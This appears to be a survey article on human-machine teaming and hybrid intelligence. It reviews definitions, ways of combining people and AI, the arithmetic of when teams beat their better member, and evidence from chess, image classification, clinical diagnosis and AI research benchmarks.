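# Human-machine teaming and hybrid intelligence: whether machine teammates speed work and reduce human biases

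## What a human-machine team is and how its results are judged

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines whose contributions combine into a single result. Examples are a radiologist reading a chest scan with software that marks suspicious spots, and a fighter pilot flying beside an autonomous drone. Researchers have proposed such teams since the early 1960s, hoping that the different strengths of people and machines would make the team faster or more accurate than either alone. Whether a team achieves this depends a good deal on how the people and machines share the work, and how researchers judge the result depends on what they compare it with.

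The field uses several terms with similar meanings and no sharp boundaries between them. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use "human-machine interaction" for any exchange through an interface and "human-machine collaboration" for exchanges that serve a shared goal. They describe "teaming" as a closer partnership and apply "human-autonomy teaming" to people working with machines that act independently in a role of their own.

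"Hybrid intelligence" is a research programme that aims to combine human and machine abilities to achieve what neither achieves alone. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, set three conditions for it. Person and machine must work on the task collectively, their joint result must be better than either could have reached separately, and both must keep learning from each other. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that the learning condition excludes most systems that draw on both kinds of intelligence. Its example is Teachable Machine, a program that lets a user train a classifier by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs, in which the machine learns but the user doesn't. The condition of better results is also awkward, because it builds success into the definition. A pair that does worse than its machine alone is still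 a team, and someone has to measure its results to find out whether it does.

### Teammate or tool

A machine can be useful without being a teammate. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a pilot's trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both. The pilot sets the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, because its function is rigid and easy to check, whereas relying on the drone means giving up control and hoping it will help when needed. The paper lists five things that a machine teammate requires: the capacity to act on its own initiative, communication, intentions that the person can understand, a shared understanding of the task and of who does what, and work in which each side depends on the other.

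Scan-reading software that only marks spots has few of the qualities of a teammate. It would be closer to one if it requested an earlier scan without being prompted, explained what it was checking for, and adapted when the radiologist kept overlooking one region of the lung.

Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No “AI” in Teams*, use a stricter definition. They require a team to have at least two humans, so one radiologist with one program is only a person with an assistant. The machine also needs its own view of the team's goals. A voice-activated speaker that answers commands is a shared resource, but a rescue vehicle could count as a member if it detected more signs of life at another location and told the crew to reconsider the search plan.

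Many people think the teammate metaphor is a mistake. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reviews the dispute and quotes the researcher Advait Sarkar's complaint that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather build "supertools", meaning powerful but predictable devices that leave the user in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) explains that the choice of metaphor affects design. Thinking of AI as a teammate leads towards conversation, imitation of human sociability and blurred responsibility, while thinking of it as a supertool leads towards control and clear responsibility. The case for the tool view looks strongest on responsibility, because if a radiologist and an AI miss a tumour, the radiologist answers for it. Even *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), which treats human teams as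 a good model for human-AI ones, concedes that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision.

Other objections are weaker. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that teaming is inherently human, and that machines cannot take part in the trust that teaming requires. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that defining teammates as human makes the argument circular, and that a machine can estimate how reliable its partners are and depend on their work to finish its own. This answers Groom and Nass, but partly by reducing "trust" to an estimate of reliability. A third camp in McCarthy's review drops both labels, speaks of "joint activity", and measures how well the people and machines perform together.

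Readers can learn little about what an experiment tested from the label "human-AI team." Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, wanted a unified understanding of the term that treated AI as a team member and more than a technological tool. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, later sorted 54 experiments on "human-AI teams" by how the members worked together. In the largest group, 18 experiments, one AI assisted one person who kept the final decision, and Hughes and Habli found it hard to say what made that AI more than a tool. A strict definition, under which people must see the machine as a teammate and it must have abilities of its own, would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments, so a broad definition is more practical.

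It is also unclear whether a more human-like machine is a better partner. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about income, reoffending and dating with the help of three AI advisers. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy, but the human-like condition had only about 30 people per task, so the study could have missed a small effect. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew on harder tasks. A human expert was secretly operating the "AI", so a weak machine can't explain the result.

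People can also feel a stronger sense of teamwork without getting more help. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study, students with a supportive AI agent rated it as less helpful than students with a more task-focused agent rated theirs, yet they used more teammate vocabulary in their reflections on the work. The difference in vocabulary is statistically significant, but the estimate of its size is very imprecise. In *Gap the (Theory of Mind)* (2025), sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but did not change performance.

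Personality may still matter. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025) studied human-AI teams that produced 7,266 display advertisements, and found that matching the AI's personality to the person's can improve their joint performance. This supports pairing compatible partners, which is a narrower claim than that more humanlike AI is better. Social design can still be useful, but a feeling of partnership is poor evidence that a team works well.

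### Four ways of joining person and machine

Suppose a hospital must decide from each chest scan whether the patient needs follow-up for possible lung cancer. A radiologist and a program can each answer this question.

In an advice arrangement, the program makes a recommendation and the radiologist makes the final decision. The program might mark a nodule and estimate an 80% chance of cancer, and the radiologist can agree or overrule it. In some versions, the person gives a first opinion before seeing the machine's. Hughes and Habli describe one such experiment on house pricing, in which people gave their own estimate and then adjusted the AI's.

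Delegation assigns each case entirely to the person or the machine. The hospital could let the program clear every scan that it rates as plainly normal and send only the rest to the radiologist. The radiologist and the program exchange no information about a scan, so the quality of the result depends on the rule that sorts the scans.

With a division of labour, the program and the radiologist both work on every scan but do different parts of the job. The program finds and measures the nodules, and the radiologist reads the patient's history and judges what the measurements mean. The measurements differ from advice, though they can look like it, because the radiologist uses them to reach an answer instead of weighing them against one.

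In statistical combination, the human and the machine each give a separate judgment, and a fixed rule merges them. If the radiologist estimates a 40% chance of cancer and the program estimates 80%, a plain average gives 60%. A rule that gives the program three times the radiologist's weight gives 70%. The hospital then follows up every patient whose combined estimate is above a threshold, without debating individual cases.

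Real workplaces mix these, but experiments have overwhelmingly studied advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. Hughes and Habli found no team whose members contributed without interacting, the nearest thing in their scheme to statistical combination, but they searched for papers that use the phrase "human-AI team" and would have missed work under other names. A disappointing average from this literature therefore mainly reflects how well people do when they take advice from machines.

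### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a radiologist alone is right on 70% of scans, a program alone on 80%, and the two together on 76%. The team is six percentage points more accurate than the radiologist but four points less accurate than the program, so whether it counts as a success depends on which of them it is compared with.

Vaccaro and colleagues separate the two comparisons. Writing H for the person's performance, M for the machine's and T for the team's:

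- Augmentation means T > H: the team does better than the person alone.
- Synergy means T > max(H, M): the team does better than the person alone and the machine alone. Many papers call this complementarity.

The hospital's team achieves augmentation but not synergy. A team can also do worse than both of its members, which here would mean scoring below 70%.

Simple arithmetic shows how the team could score 76%. Assume that each scan has a yes-or-no answer, that the radiologist and the program make mistakes independently, and that the team keeps any answer on which they agree. Out of 100 scans, both are right on 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the program is right 24 times and the radiologist 14 times. A team that always sided with the program would score 56 + 24 = 80. A team that scores 76 has chosen correctly in only 20 of the 38 disagreements,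 barely more than the 19 expected from tossing a coin. To show synergy, it would have to choose correctly in at least 25. If it chose correctly in all 38, it would score 94.

So synergy requires that the human and the machine make mistakes on different cases, and that there is some way of telling who is right when they disagree. If the radiologist also got wrong every scan that the program got wrong, the team could not score above 80, however well it chose between their answers.

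Both patterns appear in experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. The team did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were weak, but better than either people or the AI alone at identifying birds, where people were strong. McCarthy cites a 2019 chemistry study in which human intuition guided the machine's data-gathering.

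| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (invented figures) | 70% | 80% | 76% | Augmentation only |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |
| Chemical compounds | about 66% | about 72% | about 76% | Synergy |

The right comparison depends on what the hospital could do instead. If law or ethics requires a doctor to decide, the hospital can't use the program alone, and going from 70% to 76% is an improvement. If it could use the program alone, the team gets four fewer scans right per hundred than the program would. A single accuracy figure can also be misleading, because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile if it reduces rare and very serious errors, even when the machine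 is more accurate on average.

Many experiments can't show whether a team achieved synergy because they never measured the machine alone. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a collection of experiments with generative AI that AI agents keep up to date, contained 1,955 comparisons of teams with people alone. Only 171 of them also included a result for the AI alone.

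### Reading Hedges' g

Researchers measure results in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes or marks out of ten. To average results across experiments, they convert each one into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

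If 20 radiologists who work with the program average 76 correct scans out of 100, 20 who work alone average 70, and the standard deviation in both groups is 12, the groups differ by 6 / 12 = 0.50 standard deviations. Small samples slightly exaggerate this figure, and correcting for that with 40 people means multiplying by about 0.98, which gives g = 0.49. By convention, about 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

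A positive g means the team did better. Researchers flip the sign for measures such as time or errors, where lower is better. In the experiments in *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better on average than the person alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the machine (g = −0.35).

If the standard deviation had been 6, the same six extra scans would have given a g of about 1, so a large g can reflect participants who are similar to one another as well as a large benefit. An improvement of half a standard deviation in speed may also have a very different value to a patient than the same improvement in accuracy.

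### Biases and noise

Accuracy leaves out the pattern of the mistakes. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of correct judgment. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgments of the same or equivalent cases, as when two radiologists read one scan differently. The biases that matter most for human-machine teams are these:

- Anchoring: an earlier number or answer pulls a later estimate towards it, even when it is irrelevant.
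- Confirmation bias: people seek out, or give extra weight to, evidence that fits what they already believe.
- Sunk-cost effect: people persist with something because of time or money they have spent and cannot recover.
- Outcome bias: people judge a decision by how it turned out, and not by what the decider could have known.
- Decoy effect: adding an option that is clearly worse than one of two others makes people favour the one that outshines it.
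- Base-rate neglect: people give too little weight to how common something is when they judge a particular case.
- Overconfidence: people are surer of their judgments than their accuracy justifies.
- Automation bias: people accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

We need a stated standard to tell a bias from a difference of opinion. For base-rate neglect, the standard is probability theory. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have cancer, and a program flags 9 of them along with 89 of the 990 healthy patients. A flagged patient then has a 9 in 98 chance of cancer, or about 9%. A doctor who puts the chance near 90% has ignored how rare the disease is.

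### Where the views divide

Supporters of hybrid intelligence want people and machines to work together because each can catch what the other misses. Others would find out which is better at the task and let it decide alone, since they expect a weaker partner with a say to overturn more right answers than wrong ones. A third group hopes that machines can check people's judgment, because software with no stake in a past decision might catch a cognitive bias that its user can't see. Someone could hold this third view and still reject the first for most tasks. The positions differ on questions that experiments can address: whether teams beat their better member, whether people give a machine's advice the weight it deserves, whether the pairing saves time, whether human biases shrink, what new errors the machine introduces, and whether organizing the work differently would change the answers.

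## The case for combining people and machines

Supporters of human-machine teams usually make two arguments. The first is that people and machines have different strengths, so a team can give each part of the work to whichever does it better. The second is that they make different mistakes, so combining their answers can reduce errors even when both do the same job. Progress in AI weakens the first argument each time a machine masters something that only people could do. The second is harder to overturn and has better evidence.

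### Different strengths

In 1951 ten American psychologists, led by Paul Fitts, advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. To work out which jobs should go to pilots and controllers and which to machines, they compared what each did better. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out the results in a list that designers went on using for decades:

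| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
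| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

The psychologists valued people mostly for emergencies. A machine could try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, whereas an experienced controller could draw on similar cases and improvise. An autopilot, however, would react much faster than a disoriented pilot. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots and then showed them their instruments, the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft. The psychologists also thought people were poor monitors of automatic equipment, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead and stop them making serious mistakes.

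Fitts and his colleagues rightly warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later. Machines have since taken over much of what their list said people did better. Critics also saw a more basic problem with the list. They argued that once engineers can describe a task exactly, they can usually build a machine to do it, so people are left with the tasks engineers don't yet understand. Fitts came close to conceding this in 1962.

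The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together more closely than they would if each had a list of separate jobs. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that this was a sample of one. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very rare situations, while the computer turns the hypotheses into models, tests them against data and plots the graphs.

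Fitts's list could be applied once, when engineers designed the system. Licklider wanted people and machines to interact rapidly during the work, because many problems are easier to solve by guided trial and error than to specify fully in advance. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, but he argued that the partnership would be productive in the interim, which might last 10 years or 500.

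In 2019, Dellermann and colleagues defined hybrid intelligence in a way that still paired human strengths with machine strengths. People brought flexibility, empathy, creativity and common sense, and machines brought speed, consistency and pattern recognition, which had been considered a human strength in 1951. The definition also requires both partners to keep learning, so the division of work can change as their abilities do. This makes it easier to defend than a fixed list of strengths, but it still depends on people being better than machines at some part of the work.

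### What became of the chess teams

Chess provided the most famous example of such a partnership, though it later faded. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the idea that followed: "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" He tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player used a computer, and they tied 3–3.

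Between 2005 and 2008, organizers held eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments. People could enter alone, with a program, or as a combined team known as a "centaur". The first winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the programs (quoted in Los Thunderlads, *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*). He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse process. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in these tournaments, although the programs were already stronger than any human.

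This advantage didn't last. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program came first and the best centaur came third. Correspondence chess, in which players may consult engines between moves, has become very hard to win. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that a few years earlier he could still beat well-equipped opponents by out-researching them. In one 2017 game, he prepared a move that engines had missed because, at a shallow search, it seemed to lose a piece. By 2023, strong events regularly ended without a single win. He took his own title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

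Repeated draws between assisted players don't prove that the people add nothing, because equal contributions would cancel out. Chess may also be a draw when both sides play well enough. The 2017 result compares centaurs with programs more directly, but it comes from one tournament. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues more hopefully that as engines improve, the human contribution can shift from choosing moves to directing increasingly independent programs. That may well be right, but it gives up the original claim that human strategic judgment and machine calculation together find better moves.

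### Why different mistakes are enough

The second argument doesn't require the person to have any special talent. Suppose a radiologist and a program each measure the width of a nodule. Neither measures too high or too low on average, and each has an error variance (the average squared error) of 1. Let r be the correlation between their errors, so that r = 0 means the errors are unrelated and r = 1 means they are identical. The variance of the plain average is:

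(1 + 1 + 2r) / 4 = (1 + r) / 2

If a radiologist and a program are equally skilled, and the errors of each have a variance of 1, averaging their estimates reduces the variance as long as the correlation between their errors (r) is below 1. When the errors are unrelated, the variance falls to 0.5, because an overestimate by one is often partly cancelled by an underestimate by the other. With r = 0.5 it falls to 0.75, and with r = 1 there is no gain.

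The partners are rarely equally accurate. Suppose the radiologist's error variance is 4 and the program's is still 1, so that typical errors are about 2 millimetres and 1 millimetre. If the radiologist's measurement gets weight w and the program's gets 1 − w, the combined variance is:

4w² + (1 − w)² + 4rw(1 − w)

If the errors are independent, the last term is zero and the best weight for the radiologist is w = 0.2. The variance is then 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the program alone, so a much weaker partner can still improve the result. Equal weights give (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the program alone. Any w above 0 and below 0.4 is better than the program alone.

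Correlation between their errors leaves less room for improvement. The best weight for the radiologist is (1 − 2r) / (5 − 4r), which falls to 0.125 when r is 0.25 and to zero when r is 0.5, where the radiologist's measurement adds nothing to the program's. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, which means using the radiologist's answer as a clue to the errors they share and subtracting part of it. A hospital seems unlikely to do this. In general, the weaker partner should get a positive weight only when r is below the stronger partner's typical error divided by the weaker partner's.

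This argument can still hold if the machine has common sense, but adding a human helps less as the machine improves. If the program's variance fell to 0.25, the radiologist should get no weight once r reached 0.25. Even with independent errors, the best combination would cut the variance by only about 6%, compared with 20% before. This shrinking benefit is a fair argument for letting the stronger party decide alone.

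People and machines often make different errors because they have different information. The radiologist may have spoken to the patient, while the program may have learned from far more scans than anyone could read. Nanyang Technological University's *Better Together* summarizes a framework by Vivek Choudhary and colleagues for "human-AI ensembles", in which a person and an AI do the same task without specializing. The researchers expect the AI to do best alone when the data are complex and fully available to it, but they expect the ensemble to do better when the person has know-how that the data don't capture and both members are better than chance.

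*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who weighed an AI's signal perfectly could never do worse for having seen it, but would gain less the more it overlapped with what they already knew. Real people may instead count the overlapping evidence twice.

### Tests on images, chess moves and diagnoses

A team can't average labels such as "bear" or diagnoses such as pneumonia the way it can average widths, so it needs another way to settle disagreements. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out and tested the conditions for a gain from combining people and machines on such classifications. They took 1,200 photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects in 16 categories, and distorted each to four different degrees. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who also rated their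 confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, all from the 2010s, classified the same pictures.

A statistical model then combined the answers from pairs made up of a person and a network, two people, or two networks. The researchers used pictures with known labels to estimate how informative each answer and confidence level was, then measured the model's accuracy on other pictures. Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both the pair of people and the pair of networks. This is a harder test than beating one person and one network, since a second opinion of the same kind also helps.

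Many pairs of one person and one network passed the test. The correlation between the underlying scores of a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A person could therefore gain more from a less accurate network than from a second person, and a network could gain more from a less accurate person than from a second network.

The gain appeared only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always a better partner for a person than a second person was. If human and machine judgments were uncorrelated, a gain would be possible across a wider difference in accuracy, but a large enough difference would still rule it out. Mathematically, more correlation hurts the mixed pair until the correlation reaches the ratio of the weaker partner's ability to the stronger's, the same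 turning point as in the nodule example.

Confidence ratings helped settle disagreements. On the most distorted pictures, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their chosen labels. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when it also used both partners' confidence and corrected for the mistakes each tended to make on particular categories. A hospital would have to estimate the quantities behind these adjustments from its own past cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the theory of Steyvers and colleagues treats such quantities as known, and explores how uncertainty about them could make gains harder to achieve in practice.

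Shoresh and Loewenstein show how much can depend on knowing whom to trust. They built simulated chess teams from Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. With members of nearly equal strength, the average scores per game were:

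| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| Team, with a manager able to simulate the opponent | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but it was only a moderately good manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if an expert, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the rest of the game. The trained manager was given only the position, not the two suggested moves, and did better by learning where each team member tended to be stronger.

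The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. With a modest gap in strength between the members, the team still beat its better member. With larger gaps, it no longer did so under the engine or the trained manager, but it still did under the manager that could simulate the opponent. That manager rarely chose the weaker member's move, which suggests that the gain came from a few decisive moves. No such manager is available in a real game. Maia also only imitates a human player, so the experiment isolates the problem of choosing between partners and can't show how well a real person would solve it.

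The largest test of the argument from mistakes comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

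The researchers first matched different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy, with a separate weight for each model and one shared by all the physicians. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested the combined lists on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

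Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician's answers still improved every model, as well as the group of five. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

A weaker partner could help because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. Wrong answers from physicians and models tended to be spread across a vocabulary of more than 83,000 disorders, while correct answers matched and so accumulated points.

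This is good evidence that physicians and models together can outperform either alone when they make different mistakes, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper bound for clinical practice. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations before those in use in late 2026. Adding physicians helped the best model least, so the gain may well be smaller with current systems, unless the mistakes these systems still make are ones that physicians rarely make.

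In both the image study and the diagnosis study, people answered without seeing the machine's answer, and a fixed rule merged the two afterwards. The results therefore support statistical combination, but they don't show that a doctor who discusses a case with an AI will reach the same accuracy. Zöller and colleagues leave open whether giving the merged list to the physician in charge, as a recommendation, would improve the final diagnosis.

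## The case for leaving the decision to the stronger party

When one member of a team is clearly more accurate than the other, most of the weaker member's corrections will be wrong. Suppose a program is right on 90% of scans and a radiologist on 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 scans in every 100, and the program is right on 27 of those. A radiologist who overrules it without some special reason will be wrong about four times in five. If the program's accuracy improves to 99%, it is right in about 98% of disagreements.

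People who hold this view would test the person and the machine on the task and give the decision to whichever does better. The stronger party could be the person. They object only to letting the weaker party change the answer.

### Experts and simple formulas

The evidence for this view is older than modern AI. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would succeed or a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 such comparisons and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and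 experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, there was little difference in accuracy.

Many of these formulas only added up a few facts about each case, so why did they win? One reason is that a formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, and people don't. Suppose a doctor predicts recovery times with a sensible mental rule, but tiredness or the memory of the previous patient pushes each prediction up or down. If those shifts have nothing to do with the patient, then:

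doctor's accuracy = rule's accuracy × doctor's consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Consistency is the correlation between the doctor's actual predictions and those the doctor's rule would have given. If the rule's accuracy is 0.5 and the doctor's consistency is 0.8, the doctor's accuracy is 0.4. A formula that copied the rule would have an accuracy of 0.5 without using any information the doctor lacks.

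In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg built a formula for each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own judgments of personality tests. The formulas generally did better than the clinicians they were modeled on.

Some of a doctor's inconsistency may reflect real knowledge that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Meehl thought such cases were uncommon, and an expert who makes exceptions too often puts back the noise that the formula removed.

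### Formal limits on teams

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) specify exactly how good a person's corrections have to be in yes-or-no decisions. They assume that the team keeps any answer on which the person and the machine agree. If the machine is the more accurate of the two, the team achieves synergy only when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

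The proof takes a few steps:

1. The team's answer differs from the machine's only where the person overrules the machine.
2. The question has two possible answers, so each override either fixes a mistake or creates one.
3. The team therefore beats the machine only if it fixes more mistakes than it creates.
4. The machine already beats the person, so a team that beats the machine beats both.

The result doesn't require the person and the machine to make independent errors, and it allows the person to use anything they know about the case.

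Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw a real or simulated AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one, radiologists judged knee MRI scans and disagreed with a simulated AI 507 times. They kept their own answer 440 times, 202 times correctly and 238 times incorrectly. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% before they saw the AI's answers and 80% for the AI alone. A small part of the shortfall came from 11 cases in which a radiologist dropped an answer that both had got right, which broke the agreement assumption.

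The AI was more accurate than the doctors in four of the seven studies, and none of those teams achieved synergy. The doctors were slightly or moderately more accurate in the other three, and all of those teams achieved it. Seven studies can't establish a general rule, but supporters of the stronger-party view would expect this pattern.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest otherwise, since doctors in all four studies kept their first answer in about two-thirds or more of their disagreements with the machine. The doctors overrode the machine many times, but too often when it was right.

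A hospital might try to avoid this by merging the two judgments with a fixed rule, such as trusting whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that such a rule can do worse than even the less accurate party, unless it in effect always follows the same party. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and to rules that use only the probabilities the two parties state. It holds even when both parties are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the cases to which a party gives a 90% chance turn out positive.

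An invented example of 150 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| Radiologist's estimate | Program's estimate | Patients | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The radiologist and the program are both calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom the radiologist gives a 90% chance of cancer, 90 have it, and of the 50 given a 40% chance, 20 do. The program's figures are the same. If each answers "cancer" whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is right on 120 of the 150 patients. They disagree on 20 patients, none of whom has cancer. A rule that follows the more confident party answers "cancer" for all 20, so it is right on only 110 patients overall. Averaging the two estimates also gives 110 correct answers.

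This worst-case example is contrived. A hospital with records of past cases would notice that disagreement meant no cancer, and could then get 130 right. The theorem covers rules chosen without such records. Steyvers and colleagues and Zöller and colleagues both fitted their rules to cases with known answers, so the theorem doesn't contradict the gains they found. It also has an exception, which is that following a calibrated party is always safe when that party is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

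Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study how similar two parties' mistakes can be before combining their answers stops helping. In their model, each party's evidence follows a bell curve, and a rule combines the parties' answers and confidence. Above some level of correlation between their errors, no such rule can beat the better party. When the parties tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree mainly on cases where both are unsure, so their confidence is little help in choosing between their answers.

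Guo and colleagues checked this on 4,000 pairs, each made up of a person and a network, from the image study by Steyvers and colleagues. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% in accuracy on average, while the rest gained 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Their simple formula for the threshold works only when both parties are barely better than guessing, so a hospital couldn't apply it to good radiologists. The limit also doesn't cover discussions where the two parties reach an answer that neither had at the start.

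### How much human advantage remains in 2026

None of these results establishes whether the human or the machine is the stronger party. AI research is a useful place to look because people have long expected that judging what to try next would remain a human strength.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that judgment on eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. A person or a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, then took the best human attempt on each problem and measured how much computing a model needed to match its score.

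Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. Since December 2025, the figure for leading models has doubled about every three months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while a human attempt cost $9,123.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The experts had no clear advantage in originality, since neither they nor the models submitted anything with a wholly new component.

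Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scoring, which research problems often lack. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts also had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help. The study therefore shows who did better alone, but it does not test whether an expert could have improved Opus 5.5's results by checking them for flukes.

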